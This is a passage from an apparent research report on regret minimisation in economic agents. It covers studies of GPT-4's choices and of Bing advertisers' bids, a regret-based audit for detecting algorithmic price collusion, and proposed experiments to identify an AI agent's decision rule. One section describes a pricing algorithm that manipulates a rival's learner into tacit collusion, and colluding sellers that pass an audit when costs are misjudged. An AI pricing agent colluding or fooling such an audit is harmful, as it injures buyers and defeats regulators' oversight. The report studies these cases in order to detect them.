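Park and colleagues also prove that a prior can lead to low external regret. In their model of training, each text pairs noisy signs of what a person wants with that person's best choice. For example, a log might record that a viewer clicked on film A three times, film B eight times and film C five times, and the viewer might name B as their favourite in a survey. If people's wants and the noise both follow normal distributions, a model that learns to predict the best choice will act as if it added random noise to each action's total past loss and picked the action with the lowest result. This is a well-known way to keep external regret low.

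The distribution of wants in the training text is a prior, so a model can have low external regret because it has one. Park and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, because the companies have not published how they trained their models. When the researchers fitted the noisy-choice model to GPT-4, it matched GPT-4's behaviour in many of the low-regret cases but not in those where GPT-4 failed.

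### Reading regret from real bids and prices

Nekipelov and colleagues studied a week of real bids from nine Bing advertising accounts in one industry. They picked accounts that changed their bids up to several times an hour and so probably used software. Outsiders don't know what a click is worth to an advertiser, so for each possible value, the researchers calculated how much more the advertiser would have earned with the best fixed bid. They chose as their estimate the value that gave the smallest relative shortfall.

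For almost 30 per cent of the listings in a typical account, some value brought the shortfall to practically zero. For the rest, the smallest shortfall was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Nekipelov and colleagues think the software was still learning how to bid on many of these listings.

They also estimate that advertisers bid about 60 per cent of what a click is worth. A regret minimiser with no information bids half in a first-price auction, but the similarity means little because advertisers on Bing pay the lowest bid that would have kept their position, not their own bid. The estimated values also depend on the assumption that external regret is low.

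The same assumption limits later work. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applies a version of the method to 120 bidders, trying every value from 1 to 60 and keeping the one with the least regret. Because the value is chosen to minimise a bidder's regret, the small regret that results isn't evidence about how the bidder decides. Predicting new bids is a fairer test. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) found that models of bidders as no-regret learners predicted bids on Bing better than models in which bidders always give their best response. This suggests that advertisers adjust over time, which learners do whether or not they have a prior.

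Regulators might also use regret to detect collusion. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical audit of the data that a seller's pricing algorithm collects. A seller passes if its regret is low, meaning that it nearly maximises its profit given its rivals' prices. A seller that keeps its prices high as part of a tacit understanding fails, because it could earn more by undercutting its rivals.

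In the refined version, Hartline, Wang and Zhang explain why external regret is too weak for this audit. A seller that knows when demand is strong can earn more than it would have at any fixed price, even if it charges more than the most profitable price on strong-demand days. The researchers also construct a market in which one seller manipulates another's learning algorithm so that both often charge more than they would in competition, although neither has external regret in the long run. The audit therefore uses *calibrated regret*, which compares the seller's profit with what it could have earned by replacing each price it used with another, such as charging 9 whenever it had charged 10.

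The result depends on what the auditor believes about costs. Suppose a seller charges 10 and sells 6 units a day, when it could have sold 10 units at a price of 8. If each unit costs 4, the seller earns 36 when it could have earned 40, so its regret is 4. If each unit costs 6, the seller earns 24 and would have earned only 20 at the lower price, so it has no regret. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations, where colluding sellers looked competitive once the auditor allowed for costs far above the true ones. The problem also arises when inferring an AI agent's decision rule from its behaviour, because the agent's objective is usually private.

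### Tests that would tell the rules apart

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by running experiments in which they set the payoffs. Several such experiments could show whether an AI agent minimises its maximum regret over its counterparts' possible types, but nobody appears to have run them on a language model or a deployed agent.

In one experiment, a developer could train copies of a buying agent in markets that have the same types of seller but different proportions of low-cost ones. The proportions must differ during training, because an agent that has stopped learning makes the same offers however the market changes. The developer also needs a market with an extra type of seller, to rule out an agent that simply ignores its surroundings.

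| Training market | Offer if the agent maximises average payoff | Offer under minimax regret | Offer under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of sellers have a cost of 20, the rest 60 | 60 | 20 with probability 57%, 60 with probability 43% | 60 |
| 60% of sellers have a cost of 20, the rest 60 | 20 | The same | 60 |
| As in the row above, but one seller in 1,000 has a cost of 40 | 20 | 20 with probability 29%, 40 with 40%, 60 with 31% | 60 |

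A regret minimiser ignores a change in the share of one type of seller from 30 to 60 per cent, but reacts strongly to one unusual seller in a thousand. An agent trained for average reward does the reverse. With a language model, a researcher could vary the proportions in the fine-tuning examples. Stating the proportions in the prompt would work poorly, because it would give the model a prior, which a sensible player would use.

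Another experiment would check how the agent randomises. If the parts are worth *v* ≥ 60 to the buyer, the minimax-regret buyer offers 20 with probability 40/(*v* − 20). This probability falls from 80 per cent at *v* = 70 to 57 per cent at *v* = 90 and 50 per cent at *v* = 100. Distinguishing 57 per cent from 50 per cent would take several hundred trials.

A falling probability would not be enough to show that a buyer minimises regret. A buyer that thinks both costs equally likely, and sometimes makes mistakes, also makes the offer of 20 less often as *v* rises, reaching the same 50 per cent when *v* is 100. Park and colleagues fitted a noisy-choice model of this kind to GPT-4. Multiplying every amount by ten distinguishes the two buyers. The regret minimiser keeps the same probabilities, while the buyer that makes mistakes becomes more consistent, because the difference between its options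 grows and its errors stay the same size.

Researchers could get further evidence by adding an option the agent never takes and checking whether its other choices change. In the earlier three-option example, a regret minimiser never chooses *c*, but adding *c* raises its probability of choosing *b* from 45 to 82 per cent.

But a language model may have picked up a similar habit from people, who often favour an option more when an inferior version of it is also available. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect. The experiment should therefore include a separate trial in which the added option pays −20 in the first state and 4 in the second. This option is worse in both states than *b*, which pays 0 and 5, so it might make a model with the human habit more likely to choose *b*. It would not change a regret minimiser's choice, because it is not the best option in either state.

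When Bansal and colleagues gave agents 100 search results instead of three, customers whose agents ran on GPT-4o did 4 per cent worse, those with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning 44 per cent worse and those with Sonnet 4 65 per cent worse. This is not a version of the test above, because the extra businesses were real options and changed whom the agents contacted and which proposals came first. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents received more poor proposals early and accepted them.

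These experiments test how an agent deals with unknown types. To test whether the agent also relies on knowing the other side's plan, a researcher could use the bargaining game in which each side names a price. With values between 0 and 100, a regret-minimising buyer who values the item at 80 names a price of about 53 if it does not know how the seller sets its price. If the researcher reveals the seller's rule from the minimax-regret equilibrium, the buyer should raise its price to about 62.

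The nearest existing work is *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), which used multiple-choice questions to test whether 14 language models, up to GPT-4 Turbo, choose as economic theory recommends. The topics include irrelevant alternatives, unknown probabilities and Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The answer key follows expected-utility theory, and one cannot tell from a wrong answer which other rule, if any, the model used.

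The questions on irrelevant alternatives could not show whether a model uses minimax regret, because they involve either guaranteed outcomes or lotteries with stated probabilities. In both cases, the option with the least expected regret also has the highest expected payoff, so minimising expected regret and maximising expected payoff lead to the same choice.

The questions on unknown probabilities draw on Ellsberg's work, which includes bets on a ball drawn from an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow. A maximin agent prefers a bet on red to one on blue, and a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", as many people do. An agent that minimises its largest expected regret prefers blue to red, because a bet on red could lose to blue up to two thirds of the time, while a bet on blue loses to red only a third of the time. It prefers "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow"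 for the same reason. A Bayesian who thinks that more than 30 of the balls are blue makes both of these choices too. Questions based on this urn can therefore identify a maximin agent, but they can't distinguish a regret minimiser from an agent with a prior.

Raman and colleagues also set the models to give their most likely answer every time, which hides any randomising. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the 14 models, did no better than guessing when asked for the best response to an opponent's known action. Current models are far stronger, but a researcher should still check this skill first, because a model without it can't be following any of these concepts.
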